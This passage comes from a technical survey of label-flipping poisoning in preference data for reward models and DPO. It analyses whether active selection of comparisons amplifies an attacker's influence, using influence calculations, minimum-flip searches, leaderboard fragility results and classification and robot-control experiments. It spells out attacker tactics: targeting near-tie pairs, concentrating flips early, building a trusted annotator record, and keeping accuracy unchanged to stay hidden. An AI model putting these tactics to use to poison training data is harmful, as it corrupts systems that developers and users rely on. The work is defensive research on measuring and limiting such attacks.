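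| Dataset | Curvature (accuracy, product) | One flip on a clear pair | One flip on a tied pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 50 clear and 50 tied | 5.25, 12.5 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Active, 100 tied | 0, 25 | No such pair | 0.04 |
| Active, 50 tied | 0, 12.5 | No such pair | 0.08 |
| Active, 10 clear and 90 tied | 1.05, 22.5 | 0.95 | 0.04 |

When a near-tie rule uses all 100 labels on tied pairs, an attacker who wants the model to favour the product gets half as much from each flip as in a random dataset of the same size, so the amplification factor for the product parameter is 0.5. If the developer stops at 50 tied labels, which carry as much information about the product parameter as the random dataset does, the factor is 1. In both cases, the model learns nothing about accuracy.

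The last row shows amplification and is more realistic, since few rules ignore part of the pool completely. With only ten clear pairs, one flip moves the accuracy parameter by 0.95 instead of 0.19, a factor of 5. (The approximation is rough for a shift this large. Refitting the model to the expected counts gives 0.73 and 0.18, a factor of 4.) The false labels that gain influence are those on pairs the rule seldom selects, so an attacker has fewer of them to flip. An attacker who controls a tenth of the labels gets five clear pairs under random selection and one under active selection. The total shift is about 0.95 in both cases, because the exposure ratio of 0.2 cancels the potency ratio of 5.

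In the random dataset, flipping a label has an influence of 0.19 on clear pairs and 0.08 on tied pairs, but this difference depends on the scale. One flip among 50 identical pairs changes a response's share of the votes by 2 percentage points, and the fitted model reproduces that share. Its prediction falls from 88% to 86% for the clear pairs and moves from 50% to 52% for the tied pairs. Which flip does more harm depends on whether the developer cares about the probabilities or about which response wins.

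### What the example leaves out

The calculation assumes a finished dataset, but active selection proceeds in repeated rounds, and a flip has the most influence in the early ones. After ten tied labels the curvature is only 2.5, and one flip moves the product parameter by 0.4, raising the model's prediction from 50% to about 60%. A near-tie rule would then rank these pairs below any whose predictions are closer to 50%, and might stop requesting the honest labels that would correct the error. A D-optimal rule would barely change its ranking of them, because $p(1-p)$ falls only from 0.25 to 0.24. Two rules could therefore have similar influence per flip on a fixed list of queries, but a flip could affect their later selections quite differently.

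The effect of a flip also depends on the honest margin. A shift of 0.04 can change the winner when the margin is 0.03, but not when it is 2. An attack success rate based on wins would count the first case as a full success and ignore the second. But random variation in the honest labels also decides close pairs. With 100 tied labels, the standard error of the product parameter is 0.2, five times the shift from one flip, so an experimenter would need several flips or many repeated runs to distinguish the attack from chance.

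The largest gap is that reward models and policies are non-linear. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) did the calculation for a reward model of realistic size, fine-tuned from Llama-3-8B with 42 million trainable parameters. Its Hessian would have more than $10^{15}$ entries, so they approximated its inverse from the gradients of the individual labels. They also compressed each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes to make storage possible.

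Their method measures how much each label raises or lowers the loss on a chosen validation set. In one test they flipped 6.56% of 15,000 labels so that the longer response won, and the influence scores identified the flipped labels better than GPT-4o and several outlier detectors did. This is good evidence that the scores rank labels well by influence. Predicting an amplification factor is more demanding because the factor is a ratio of average magnitudes, so an approximation error that differs between the two datasets would distort it. Flipping a few dozen labels in each dataset and retraining would be a sensible way to check the prediction.

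### Selection rules that cap influence

An active rule can also limit what any one flip does. For a pair with predicted probability $p$, statisticians define the leverage as

$$h = p(1-p)\,\Delta\psi^\top H^{-1}\Delta\psi.$$

To first order, one flip also changes the model's predicted probability for that pair by this amount. In the random dataset above, the change is 0.02 for both kinds of pair, the same 2 percentage points as before.

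Without regularisation, the leverages of all the labels in a dataset add up to the number of parameters that the labels determine. If $N$ labels determine all $d$ parameters, the average leverage is $d/N$ whichever rule chose the pairs. So with equal budgets, active selection can redistribute the effect of randomly placed flips on the pairs they fall on, but it can't increase the average. In the dataset of 10 clear and 90 tied pairs, each clear pair has a leverage of 0.1 and each tied pair 0.011, and the average is still 0.02.

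D-optimal design chooses the proportions of pairs that maximise the determinant of $H$. By the Kiefer–Wolfowitz equivalence theorem, proved in 1960, these proportions also distribute leverage most evenly, in that they minimise the largest leverage anywhere in the pool, reducing it to exactly $d/N$. With two kinds of pair, the D-optimal proportions are half and half, which random selection already achieves in the invented pool.

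Now suppose 90% of the pool is clear pairs. A random draw of 100 contains about ten tied pairs, and a flip on one of them moves the product parameter by 0.4 and the prediction by 10 points. D-optimal selection would still take 50 of each, so the same flip would move them by only 0.08 and 2 points, an amplification factor of 0.2. The influence of a flip on a clear pair would rise from 0.11 to 0.19. An attacker who looks for the most sensitive label in the dataset would therefore be worse off under D-optimal selection than under random selection.

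Real pipelines only approximate the theorem's conditions. The theorem concerns ideal proportions and assumes the experimenter can repeat a pair as often as needed, while a developer picks distinct pairs in batches, using probabilities from a model that the attacker may already have influenced. The cap is also loose when there are many features. With 4,096 features and 20,000 labels, $d/N$ is 0.2, so a single flip could move the prediction for its own pair by 20 points unless regularisation limits the change. With 160,000 labels, the cap is below 3 points. The cap applies only to the flipped pair, and a flip on a lopsided pair can move the prediction for a near-tie with similar features by more than $d/N$.

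### Searching a finished dataset for its weakest labels

Two published methods search for the smallest number of flips a capable attacker would need, since averages and caps don't give that number. A developer can run both methods on an active dataset and on a random one.

Kusaka and colleagues turn the search for a cheaper version of an existing attack into an optimisation problem. Let $a_O$ be the list of honest label probabilities, one for each pair, $a_A$ the list after the attack, and $\Phi$ the matrix whose columns are the feature differences. When the features are fixed, a linear reward model depends on the labels only through the product $\Phi a$. Any other set of labels with the same product gives the same reward model. The cheapest one solves

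$$\min_\zeta \sum_i |\zeta_i| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Phi\zeta = \Phi(a_A - a_O), \quad 0 \le a_O + \zeta \le 1.$$

For example, flipping one label whose feature difference is (1, 0) produces the same reward model as flipping two labels whose differences are each (0.5, 0). The problem is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. It idealises the situation by assuming that the attacker adjusts probabilities continuously and the developer minimises the expected loss. Kusaka and colleagues round the solution to get actual flips.

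They tested this on an attack that flips 5% of labels to make a model's answers longer. Their method cut the number of flips by 20% to 30%, depending on the model, on a dataset of 160,800 pairs, and by 8% to 13% on a dataset of 73,907. There was no reduction on a dataset of 3,820 pairs, which has fewer pairs than the models have features. The attack with fewer flips was sometimes weaker than the original when they trained whole language models. On the largest dataset, the increase in answer length for Phi-3.5-mini fell from 55% to 27%.

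To compare selection rules, the developer would choose one target reward function, compute $a_A$ from it for the pairs in each dataset, and solve the program once per dataset. Dividing the random dataset's minimum by the active dataset's minimum gives the ratio of labels needed, before any training. If the target in the invented example is a product parameter of 1, the minimum is 11.6 flips for the random dataset and 23.1 for the 100 tied pairs, a ratio of 0.5. The program also assumes that the dataset determines the reward on every pair of interest, and the 100 tied pairs don't meet that requirement for accuracy.

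Dataset size also affects the result. On synthetic data, the attacker's savings appeared once there were about five times as many labels as features, which is roughly 20,000 labels for a model with 4,096 features. A developer who used active selection to go from 200,000 labels to 20,000 would therefore remove much of the redundancy that lets an attacker flip fewer labels. But the attacker would also face fewer honest labels, and the program accounts for both effects.

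Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, ask how few labels need to be removed to change a conclusion. They study leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models and a Bradley–Terry fit gives each model a score. For two closely ranked models, they estimate each vote's influence on the score gap, remove the votes that most support the current order, and refit the scores exactly to see whether the order changes.

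On Chatbot Arena, removing 2 of 57,477 votes, about 0.003%, changed which model ranked first. In both votes, a version of GPT-4 had lost to a far weaker model. Removing 1% of the votes at random, however, left the same model in first place in 77 of 100 trials. Someone who tested only random corruption could easily have missed how fragile the result was.

The fragility came largely from the narrow margin at the top. When Huang and colleagues deleted every vote involving the second-placed model before testing, changing the leader took 38 removals. When they deleted the models in second to fifth place, it took 63. On the MT-bench leaderboard, which used expert annotators and questions designed to separate the models, it took 92 removals out of 3,355 votes, or 2.7%. A selection rule that collects more votes on the leading contenders would estimate the gap between them more precisely, but wouldn't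 widen it if the models are about equally good.

The check needs a small change to measure flips, because removing a vote only takes away its pull, which depends on how surprising the vote was, while flipping it also adds a pull in the opposite direction. The developer should therefore rank honest labels by $H^{-1}o\,\Delta\psi$, projected onto the gap of interest, and refit with the top-ranked labels reversed. (For removals, the influence formula in the paper's appendix contains an extra factor of $p(1-p)$ and should be $H^{-1}\Delta\psi\,(y-p)$, where $y$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss.) A successful search proves that a certain number of flips is enough, but a failed search proves little, because labels that seem unimportant individually can matter together. If the search succeeds with 5 flips on the active dataset and 20 on the random one, this suggests that the active dataset is more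 vulnerable but doesn't prove that it is four times as vulnerable.

### A lower bound for every selection rule

All these calculations concern particular datasets. Di and colleagues prove a limit that applies to any way of choosing comparisons. They study dueling bandits, a learning problem in which a learner repeatedly picks two actions and observes which one wins. The learner's regret is the total, over $T$ rounds, of how far both chosen actions fall short of the best one. An adversary sees each comparison and its true outcome, and may flip up to $C$ of them. If the rewards depend on $d$ features, then for any learner there is a problem on which its regret is at least of order

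$$\frac{d\sqrt{T} + dC}{\kappa},$$

where $\kappa$ is the smallest slope of the function that turns reward gaps into win probabilities.

The $dC$ term comes from a construction in which one of $d$ actions is better than the others, which are all equal, and the adversary knows which one it is. The adversary replaces the outcomes of the first $C$ comparisons involving that action with coin tosses. Each round involves two actions, so after $Cd/4$ rounds at least half of the actions have appeared fewer than $C$ times. If the better action is among them, the learner has seen nothing that distinguishes it and has lost a constant amount in nearly every round.

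Di and colleagues also give an algorithm that matches the bound up to logarithmic factors when given $C$. The algorithm selects uncertain comparisons but gives less weight to labels from the most uncertain ones, which stops any single label from moving the estimate too far. A developer can therefore select pairs actively and still limit the effect of a false label, at least when the rewards are linear.

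The bound applies to every algorithm, so a developer can't avoid the $dC$ regret in the worst case by drawing pairs at random. This doesn't mean that poisoning harms random and active selection equally, because the theorem only shows that each learner has some hard problem and doesn't compare two learners on the same one. Regret is also a poor measure of random selection, since a random learner keeps trying bad actions whether or not any labels are poisoned.

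Suppose there are ten actions, the best is worth 0.25 more than the rest and wins 75% of its comparisons, and the learner makes 10,000 random comparisons. Its regret is about 4,500 without any poisoning. Poisoning 100 comparisons doesn't change the regret, because the labels don't affect which actions the learner compares. But a developer cares about the final model. About 2,000 of the comparisons include the best action. If the adversary replaces the labels on 100 of these with coin tosses, the best action's expected win rate falls from 75% to about 74%, which is still far above the others.

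## Controlled comparisons in classification and robot control

According to the influence calculations, active selection could make a false label more or less harmful, depending on the selection rule and the pool. Experiments outside language modelling give some idea of which happens in practice. Researchers have compared active and random selection by training simple statistical models, image classifiers and simulated robots on partly wrong labels. In nearly all of these experiments, the wrong labels were accidental errors rather than attacks.

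### Uniform errors and errors on hard cases

In *Hard Cases, Bad Labels*, Uy compared the two kinds of selection on three public datasets. The task was to tell malignant from benign breast tumours (569 cases), genuine from forged banknotes (1,372), or gamma rays from background events in data for the MAGIC telescope (19,020). The learner was logistic regression, which gives each example a probability $p$ of belonging to one of two classes. It started with 20 correctly labelled examples and acquired five more labels at a time until it had 120. The active arm used uncertainty sampling, which picks the examples with $p$ closest to 0.5, much as a near-tie rule picks comparisons. Uy repeated each comparison on 100 random splits of the data, using the same split for both arms.

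Uy introduced wrong labels in two ways. With uniform errors, every label after the first 20 had the same chance of being wrong, from 2.5% to 30%. With difficulty-dependent errors, the chance was higher for hard examples. To measure difficulty independently of the learner, Uy trained a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees, on clean labels and had it estimate a probability $p_i$ for each example without using that example's own label. The difficulty $d_i = 1 - |2p_i - 1|$ is 0 when the forest is certain and 1 when it puts the probability at 50%. The chance of a wrong label is then

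$$q_i = \rho + \gamma\,(d_i - \bar d), \qquad \gamma = 0.9\,\min\left\{\frac{\rho}{\bar d},\ \frac{0.45-\rho}{1-\bar d}\right\},$$

where $\rho$ is the average error rate and $\bar d$ the average difficulty. The formula for $\gamma$ keeps every chance between 0 and 0.45.

Suppose, for illustration, that the average error rate is 10% and the average difficulty is 0.3. Then $\gamma$ is 0.3, and the chance of a wrong label ranges from 1% for the easiest examples to 31% for the hardest. If the active arm's queries had an average difficulty of 0.8, about 25% of its new labels would be wrong, compared with 10% in the random arm, so the exposure ratio would be 2.5. Uy fixed in advance which labels in the pool would be wrong and used the same list for both arms, so their exposure could differ only because they queried different examples.

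### How much of the advantage survived

Uy scored each run by its mean balanced accuracy as the number of labels grew from 20 to 120. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two classes. With clean labels, uncertainty sampling beat random sampling by 1.77 percentage points on the tumours, 1.45 on the banknotes and 1.09 on MAGIC.

Uniform errors allow a fairly direct test of potency. Both arms acquire wrong labels at the same expected rate, so if the active arm loses more accuracy, the cause must be potency or feedback. Uy found that uncertainty sampling's average advantage stayed above zero on every dataset at every error rate. The active arm's extra loss equals its advantage without errors minus its advantage with them, so on average it was less than 1.77 points on the tumours, 1.45 on the banknotes and 1.09 on MAGIC, even with 30% of the new labels wrong.

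These limits apply to the difference-in-differences, not to the amplification factor. If the random arm lost one point to errors and the active arm lost two, the extra loss would be one point, below all three limits, but the factor would be 2. Calculating the factor requires each arm's own loss, but Uy reports the differences between the arms.

On the tumours, difficulty-dependent errors cut uncertainty sampling's advantage by 0.84 to 1.26 points more than uniform errors did at six of the eight error rates (2.5% to 20%). On the banknotes, six of the eight estimates were in the same direction, but none was statistically significant. On MAGIC, only two were in that direction, and neither was significant. Uncertainty sampling's average advantage over the whole path never fell below zero. On the tumours with 30% difficulty-dependent errors, however, it finished 0.24 points behind at 120 labels,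 with an uncertainty range from 1.33 points behind to 0.91 ahead.

The size of the label budget also matters. In a longer run on the tumour data with clean labels, the advantage peaked at 2.47 points with 35 labels and had shrunk to 0.27 points by 400. The pool contained only about 455 examples, so by then both arms had acquired most of the same labels. An amplification factor would also approach 1 as the pool ran out, because both arms would have nearly the same false labels.

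### The exposure-matched control

Difficulty-dependent errors could hurt uncertainty sampling because it acquires more of them, or because an error on a hard example does more damage than one on an easy example. Uy separated these explanations as follows:

1. Run uncertainty sampling with difficulty-dependent errors and record the share of wrong labels it has acquired by the end.
2. For each of the 100 splits, average that share over the other 99, so that the target doesn't depend on the run it will be compared with.
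3. Run uncertainty sampling again with uniform errors at that rate. In the invented example, the rate would be about 25% instead of 10%.
4. Compare the balanced accuracy of the two runs at 120 labels.

The matching kept the average shares of wrong labels less than one percentage point apart on every dataset at every error rate. With exposure matched, Uy found no significant extra harm from errors on hard examples. The two significant differences were both on MAGIC, where difficulty-dependent errors did less harm than uniform ones, by 1.38 points at a 10% error rate and 1.89 points at 15%.

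This makes exposure the more likely explanation for the tumour result, but doesn't prove it. Uy matched the shares only on average and only at the final budget, so one arm could have acquired its errors earlier than the other. Both arms of the control also use uncertainty sampling, so it tests whether an error's location matters among the queries chosen by one rule, and doesn't give a potency ratio between active and random selection.

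### A gain on one measure and a loss on another

With clean MAGIC labels and a budget of 120, uncertainty sampling raised balanced accuracy by 1.12 points but lowered average precision by 2.21 points. Average precision measures how well the model ranks gamma rays above background events. The share of gamma rays detected also fell, by 3.20 points when the model could wrongly accept 1% of background events and by 9.23 points when it could accept 10%. These measures are more relevant to the telescope because, according to the dataset's documentation, accepting a background event is worse than missing a gamma ray.

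Balanced accuracy depends only on which side of a threshold each example falls, while the other measures depend on the order of the scores. Labels near the threshold may help to place it without teaching the model much about the order. Similarly, the share of pairs that a reward model ranks correctly depends only on the sign of each score gap, but reinforcement learning uses the scores themselves and favours the responses with the highest ones. An experimenter who measured only ranking accuracy could conclude that active selection helps even when it makes the reward model worse for training a policy.

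### Image classifiers that fell behind random sampling

Other experiments were less favourable to active selection. In *Improved Algorithm for Deep Active Learning under Imbalance via Optimal Separation*, Nuggehalli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained neural networks on image datasets in which some classes were rare, and replaced a fixed share of labels at random with wrong ones. On a two-class version of the CIFAR-100 image dataset with 20% of labels wrong, the existing active methods did worse than random sampling. Every example was equally likely to be mislabelled, so greater exposure to wrong labels can't explain this. For any method that beat random sampling on clean labels, the reversal implies an amplification factor above 1.

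One of these methods, GALAXY, shows how feedback could contribute. It sorts the examples by predicted score, finds the places where the labels switch from one class to the other, and requests more labels around each of them. A single false label can create a switch where none exists, and GALAXY then spends part of its budget there. Nuggehalli and colleagues prove that, in a round of $b$ labels with error rate $\eta$, the method will label around at least one unnecessary switch with probability at least

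$$1 - (1-\eta)^{b/2}.$$

With 50 labels in a round, this is 22% when 1% of labels are wrong and over 99% when 20% are. DIRECT, the paper's method, chooses the threshold that misclassifies the fewest labels, so one false label changes the count for any threshold by at most one. At the 20% error rate, it needed over 60% fewer labels than random sampling. The effect of false labels on later queries therefore depends heavily on how the selection rule uses them, even among rules that look for similar examples.

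Uy's learner had several protections that these networks lacked. It had few parameters, Uy adjusted its regularisation after every batch, and its first 20 labels were always correct. A reward model built from a language model has far more parameters and can memorise individual false labels, so in this respect it is probably more like the image classifiers.

A query rule can also select for bad labels. In *Understanding and Improving Neural Active Learning on Heteroskedastic Distributions*, Khosla, Chew and Ash (2022) mixed data sources with different amounts of label noise and found that active methods strongly favoured the noisier source, even when it consisted of plain coloured images with random labels, which offered nothing to learn. The model stays uncertain about such examples however many labels it receives. A near-tie rule has the same weakness with pairs on which honest annotators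 split evenly, and an annotator who keeps contradicting the honest labels could create more of these pairs.

Shafir, Hacohen and Weinshall (2025), in *Active Learning with a Noisy Annotator*, studied rules that work differently, such as ProbCover. It picks the example with the most neighbours in feature space, marks those neighbours as covered, and moves on to another region. ProbCover ignores the labels, so a false label can't change which examples it picks. But each label represents a whole neighbourhood, and the rule avoids requesting nearby labels that might contradict it.

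To fix this, they test each batch for suspicious labels and treat the regions around them as uncovered, so the rule samples those regions again. This improved ProbCover's accuracy in most of their tests, including some where they gave it a perfect detector of wrong labels. They also removed the suspicious labels before training, so their results measure the harm that remains after filtering.

Their budgets keep the expected number of correct labels the same. For 100 classes with two correct labels each, the learner gets 200 labels if none are wrong and 400 if half are wrong. This separates the harm done by false labels from the harm of having fewer correct ones. Flipping a label in a preference dataset does both kinds of harm.

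### Simulated teachers and walking robots

Robot-control experiments are closer to language-model training because the learner fits a Bradley–Terry reward model to comparisons and then trains a policy with it. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith et al., 2021) replaced human annotators with simulated teachers that compare two short clips of a robot's movements. One teacher always prefers the clip with the higher true reward, and another reverses that preference 10% of the time. These reversals affect easy and hard comparisons alike, whereas a teacher that follows the Bradley–Terry probabilities errs mostly on close ones (*Residual Reward Models*, 2025).

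Lee and colleagues tested several selection rules on a task in which a four-legged robot learns to walk. They compared uniform sampling with the entropy of a single model's prediction (a near-tie rule), disagreement among three reward models, coverage of different kinds of movement, and combinations of these. They ran each configuration ten times with a budget of 1,000 or 2,000 comparisons, so the erring teacher would have supplied about 100 or 200 false labels. Overall, the rules based on uncertainty produced the best walking, and coverage did no better than uniform sampling.

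This experiment includes all four kinds of run needed to calculate an amplification factor, but Lee and colleagues didn't calculate one. They plotted the results for the erring teacher without giving numerical values. They concluded that uncertainty-based rules did best in general, which doesn't establish that the ranking held for that teacher. Their code is public, and rerunning it would be an easy way to get a first estimate of the factor for preference learning with random flips.

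Two of their other findings bear on poisoning. A third teacher declared a tie whenever two clips were about equally good. The uncertainty-based rules received more ties than the other rules but still trained better policies, which suggests that near-ties are common under such rules and useful to the learner. Lee and colleagues also tried to protect the reward model by training it as if 10% of answers were random, as Christiano and colleagues did, but this barely helped with the erring teacher.

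Active selection may help only a little in control tasks, even with clean labels. *LEMUR* (2026) compared uniform sampling with an entropy rule that chose from a pool ten times larger than the number of queries, and found only a modest gain from the entropy rule. The length of the clips mattered much more than which clips the teacher saw. When the gain from clean labels is this small, even slight amplification of poisoning could make active selection worse than uniform sampling.

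In one condition of *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) flipped the labels on the pairs about which the reward model was least certain. They were comparing kinds of error rather than selection rules, but these errors would be particularly dangerous for a near-tie rule. If the false labels are on the most uncertain tenth of a pool and a near-tie rule selects exactly that tenth, every label it acquires is false. A random draw of the same size would contain 10% false labels on average, so the exposure ratio would be 10.

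Li and colleagues also tested RIME, which filters out wrong labels and was designed for uniform errors. When errors depended on features of the clips, methods without a filter outperformed it in most settings. A filter that works against careless annotators may therefore fail against an attacker who chooses which labels to falsify.

### Planted examples with correct labels

In *Adversarial Learning*, Miller, Hu and colleagues (2017) studied a deliberate attacker who planted examples instead of falsifying labels. Their classifier learned to distinguish handwritten fives from sixes and requested one label at a time. Before each request, the attacker added an image to the pool. The attacker created candidates by moving existing images onto the classifier's current decision boundary, where uncertainty is greatest, and picked the one whose label would help the classifier least. Some of these images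 looked like a five and a six superimposed. The annotator labelled the images as correctly as possible.

Uncertainty sampling selected the planted image every time. Of the tested rules, it performed best without the attack and worst under it. Random sampling resisted the attack well but performed poorly without it. Active selection clearly increased the attacker's influence here, because it chose planted images that a random draw would seldom have picked.

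Miller and colleagues defended the learner by mixing two selection rules. With some probability, the learner used uncertainty sampling, and otherwise it chose the example it expected to improve the classifier most. The attacker had picked images to score poorly on the second rule. Under attack, the mixture did better as the share of the second rule rose from 25% to 75%, while without an attack the share made little difference. Mixing in some random selection might offer similar protection, but the results they describe are for the expected-improvement rule.

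The damage was temporary. In a simpler test with two-dimensional data, the attack raised the error rate for about the first 15 queries, and then the classifier recovered. The delay was much longer with the digits. Miller and colleagues expected that false labels would probably make the damage last. They argued that an earlier attack, in *Adversarial Active Learning* (2014), was unrealistic because it depended on annotators mislabelling the planted examples. A malicious annotator, however, would mislabel examples deliberately as the means of attack.

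This method and the attack by Zhi and colleagues both require access to the pool. Zhi and colleagues report a 43% improvement in attack success over a random-selection baseline. Still, both attacks show that anyone who can predict what a rule will select has an advantage, and annotators learn something about the rule from every batch they receive.

### From accidents to attacks

None of these tasks involved language, and the results varied widely between datasets, so the effect sizes are a poor guide to those in a language-model pipeline. The mechanisms are more likely to carry over. Uncertainty rules can increase exposure, and false labels can redirect some rules much more than others. But experiments with accidental errors probably underestimate what an attacker could do with near-tie pairs.

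Random errors go both ways. If honest annotators split evenly on a pair, reversing some of their answers at random still leaves an even split. An attacker who always votes the same way shifts it:

| Honest preference for response A | With 10% of answers reversed at random | With an attacker giving 10% of answers, always against A |
|---|---|---|
| 88% | 80% | 79% |
| 50% | 50% | 45% |

The accident and the attack have almost the same effect on the clear pair. On the tied pair, the accident has no effect, while the attack turns an even split into a preference for the other response. A near-tie rule could therefore look very robust in an experiment with random errors and still be vulnerable to a consistent attacker. This might also explain why errors on hard examples did less harm on MAGIC, if the true labels of those examples are nearly random. A random error still does harm when an example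 is uncertain only because the model hasn't learned enough yet, as often happens with images.

The experiments with wrong labels measured overall accuracy or how well a robot performed its task, but attackers may want to change something else. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (Miller, Xiang and Kesidis, 2019) distinguishes attacks that make a classifier generally unusable from targeted ones that change its output on particular inputs. Someone who wants a model to recommend a product might leave accuracy and task performance almost unchanged, and would prefer to, since a drop in quality could reveal the attack.

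Accidental errors and attacks also differ in timing, because accidents occur throughout data collection while an attacker can concentrate false labels at the start. In their theory of active classification, Chen and colleagues show that a standard active algorithm with a slightly more cautious rule for discarding candidate classifiers keeps nearly its usual guarantee if, at each of a series of checkpoints, no more than an eighth of the examples seen so far are corrupted. Suppose an attacker can corrupt 100 of 10,000 examples. If the corrupted examples are spread evenly, they stay near 1% of the total and meet the condition. If they are the first 100 examples, they break the condition at the early checkpoints, and the algorithm may permanently discard the best classifier. A learner that trains on all 10,000 labels at the end is protected in both cases, because only the total number of corrupted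 labels matters.

Chen and colleagues' second algorithm works without the condition but needs extra labels, roughly in proportion to the amount of corruption. Its guarantee is also weaker. If $C$ is the total corruption among $n$ examples and $R^*$ is the error rate of the best available classifier, corruption adds a term of order $C/n$ to the error bound, compared with $R^*C/n$ for the learner that receives every label. With $R^*$ at 10%, the active learner's term is ten times larger, ignoring constants. These are upper bounds, so the actual damage need not differ by that much. The comparison also assumes that the two learners have the same number of examples, not the same number of labels.

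Measures against careless annotators could even help a malicious one. *Active Learning with Imperfect Labels* proposes assigning examples to annotators to minimise the highest chance of error, using estimates of each annotator's accuracy from past work. If the chance of error rises with the model's uncertainty and falls with the annotator's accuracy, the most uncertain examples go to the annotators with the best records. An attacker who answered honestly for long enough to earn a good record would then receive those examples.

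## Measuring the damage in the reward model and the trained policy

The classification experiments had only one model to evaluate. In a pipeline with a reward model, an experimenter can compute an amplification factor from the reward model's scores or from the policy's behaviour, and the two can differ greatly. DPO trains only one model, but the policy's implied scores allow the same measurements.

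### Promoting or demoting a target

The most direct measure for the reward model is how often it ranks the attacker's target above the competition. If $c$ is the target response and $x$ is drawn from the distribution $P$ of responses it will compete with, Wu and colleagues define the success of a promotion attack as

$$\Pr_{x \sim P}\big[r(c) \ge r(x)\big].$$

A demotion attack tries to make this probability small. $P$ is unknown, so they estimate the probability from responses in the dataset. They choose the hardest targets, promoting the response that a clean model scored lowest and demoting the one it scored highest.

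Their reward model was a LLaMA-7B trained on 30,000 response pairs labeled for harmlessness. The attack flips the labels of pairs in which the response to be promoted, or a similar one, lost. Flipping 0.3% of the labels, about 90, was enough for 100% success at both promotion and demotion. Because training was expensive, they did only one run, so they had no estimate of how much the result would vary. In simulated robot control, where they did five runs, flipping 10% of labels brought success to about 90% on one task but just over 50% on two others.

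Wu and colleagues attribute the language result to the dataset, which has relatively few distinct prompts and responses. A target therefore has many near-copies whose labels the attacker can flip. An active rule that favours variety would select fewer of these near-copies, giving the attacker fewer labels to flip but also leaving fewer honest labels on responses like the target.

The measure can mislead if the competing responses answer different prompts. Kusaka and colleagues point out that the optimal policy stays the same when the scores of all responses to a prompt shift by the same amount. If poisoning raised every response to the target's prompt equally, the target would appear to have been promoted, but the optimal policy would not choose it more often. The experimenter should therefore compare the target with other responses to the same prompt. Even then, the measure covers only targets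 that someone has thought to test, and it doesn't show by how much a target outscores its competitors.

### Reversed rankings and shifted scores

An experimenter can catch unanticipated changes by counting the pairs in a fixed set that the clean and poisoned reward models rank in opposite orders. Both arms need the same set, drawn independently of either selection rule. Pairs queried under a near-tie rule would be a poor choice because close rankings reverse easily. Two clean models trained from different random seeds will also disagree on some pairs, so the experimenter has to subtract that rate before attributing the rest to the attack.

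A count of reversals gives the same weight to a trivial pair as to a dangerous one. It also ignores a score gap that shrinks from 4 to 0.1, since the order stays the same. The size of the shift captures this. Let $g = r(x,y) - r(x,z)$ be the gap between two responses to one prompt, and let $s$ be the standard deviation of such gaps over a reference set of pairs unrelated to the attack. The normalised shift is

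$$\frac{g_{\text{poisoned}}}{s_{\text{poisoned}}} - \frac{g_{\text{clean}}}{s_{\text{clean}}}.$$

Taking gaps within a prompt removes any offset, and dividing by $s$ removes differences in scale. Many pipelines rescale rewards before reinforcement learning, and for those the normalised shift is the right measure. If the developer's pipeline uses raw scores, halving them all has the same effect on the optimal policy as doubling the penalty $\beta$, so normalising would hide a real change. Reporting the raw gaps as well is safest.

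Offsets can make raw scores hard to interpret. In *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms*, Entezami and Naseh (2025) imagine a fine-tuning service that secretly flips labels on its customers' hate-speech examples. Using 6,192 preference pairs, a quarter of which involved hate speech, they found that poisoned reward models generally gave higher scores than clean ones to a test set related to hate speech. They conclude that the poisoned models encourage such content. They may well be right, but a model that raised every score by the same amount would give the same result. Comparing scores for harmless and hateful responses to the same prompts would settle which explanation is correct.

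### Why accuracy can hide an attack

Held-out accuracy is the share of unseen, honestly labelled pairs on which the reward model agrees with the annotator. It is the easiest measure to obtain but the least informative about a targeted attack.

In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) randomly flipped labels in four public preference datasets and trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. They describe performance as unaffected until 30–40% of the labels are flipped. With 30% flipped, 14 of their 16 combinations of model and dataset kept more than 88% of their peak accuracy.

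In the worst case, a model kept 79% of its peak accuracy, which is a larger loss than it sounds because guessing is right half the time. If the peak was 70%, the model was right on about 55% of pairs and had lost roughly three quarters of its advantage over guessing. Most of the models tolerated random flips well, though.

The reason is that random flips shrink score gaps without reversing them. If honest annotators choose a response with probability $p$ and a share $\varepsilon$ of labels is flipped at random, the reward model sees it win with probability

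$$p' = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,p.$$

With 30% of the labels flipped, a 98% win probability for the better response falls to 69%, and an 88% probability falls to 65%. The score gaps shrink from 4 to 0.8 and from 2 to 0.6, but the better response still scores higher in both cases. The trained models' predicted probabilities also drifted towards 50% as the noise increased. On the UltraFeedback dataset, their calibration error, the average mismatch between predicted and actual win rates, fell from 0.183 to 0.086, so a developer who monitored only calibration would have thought the data had improved.

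Both lines of work use the PKU-SafeRLHF data. Reward models kept 85–94% of their peak accuracy when 30% of the labels were flipped at random, whereas Wu and colleagues needed to poison only 0.3% of the data to control the ranking of a target, with minimal loss of accuracy. These results show that a reward model can keep most of its overall accuracy despite many flipped labels and still be easy to manipulate on a single question. The hundredfold difference in the amount of poisoned data doesn't measure how much more effective the targeted attack is, because the outcomes differ.

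A narrow attack can hardly affect average accuracy. If vaccine pairs make up 0.5% of the test set and the attacker reverses every one, accuracy falls by at most half a point. That is less than the standard error, which is one point with 2,000 test pairs and 70% accuracy. Even a broad attack can be hard to detect. Entezami and Naseh flipped half of their hate-speech labels, an eighth of the whole dataset, and the accuracy of their GPT-2 reward model fell from 66.65% to 66.00%. Wu and colleagues think that even a loss of more than ten points doesn't necessarily discredit a dataset, because people disagree so much about preferences.

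Accuracy is still worth measuring because it can be used to detect crude attacks. The experimenter also needs accuracy from the clean runs to match the arms when active selection uses fewer labels.

### What the trained policy does

The rate at which the policy produces the target behaviour is the closest of these measures to actual harm. Wu and colleagues found that it was already 93% after reinforcement learning with 1% of labels flipped. For this test they picked a target at random instead of the one with the lowest clean score. The drop from 100% in the reward model, with 0.3% of labels flipped, to 93% in the policy, with 1% flipped, therefore isn't a reliable estimate of how much reinforcement learning weakened the attack.

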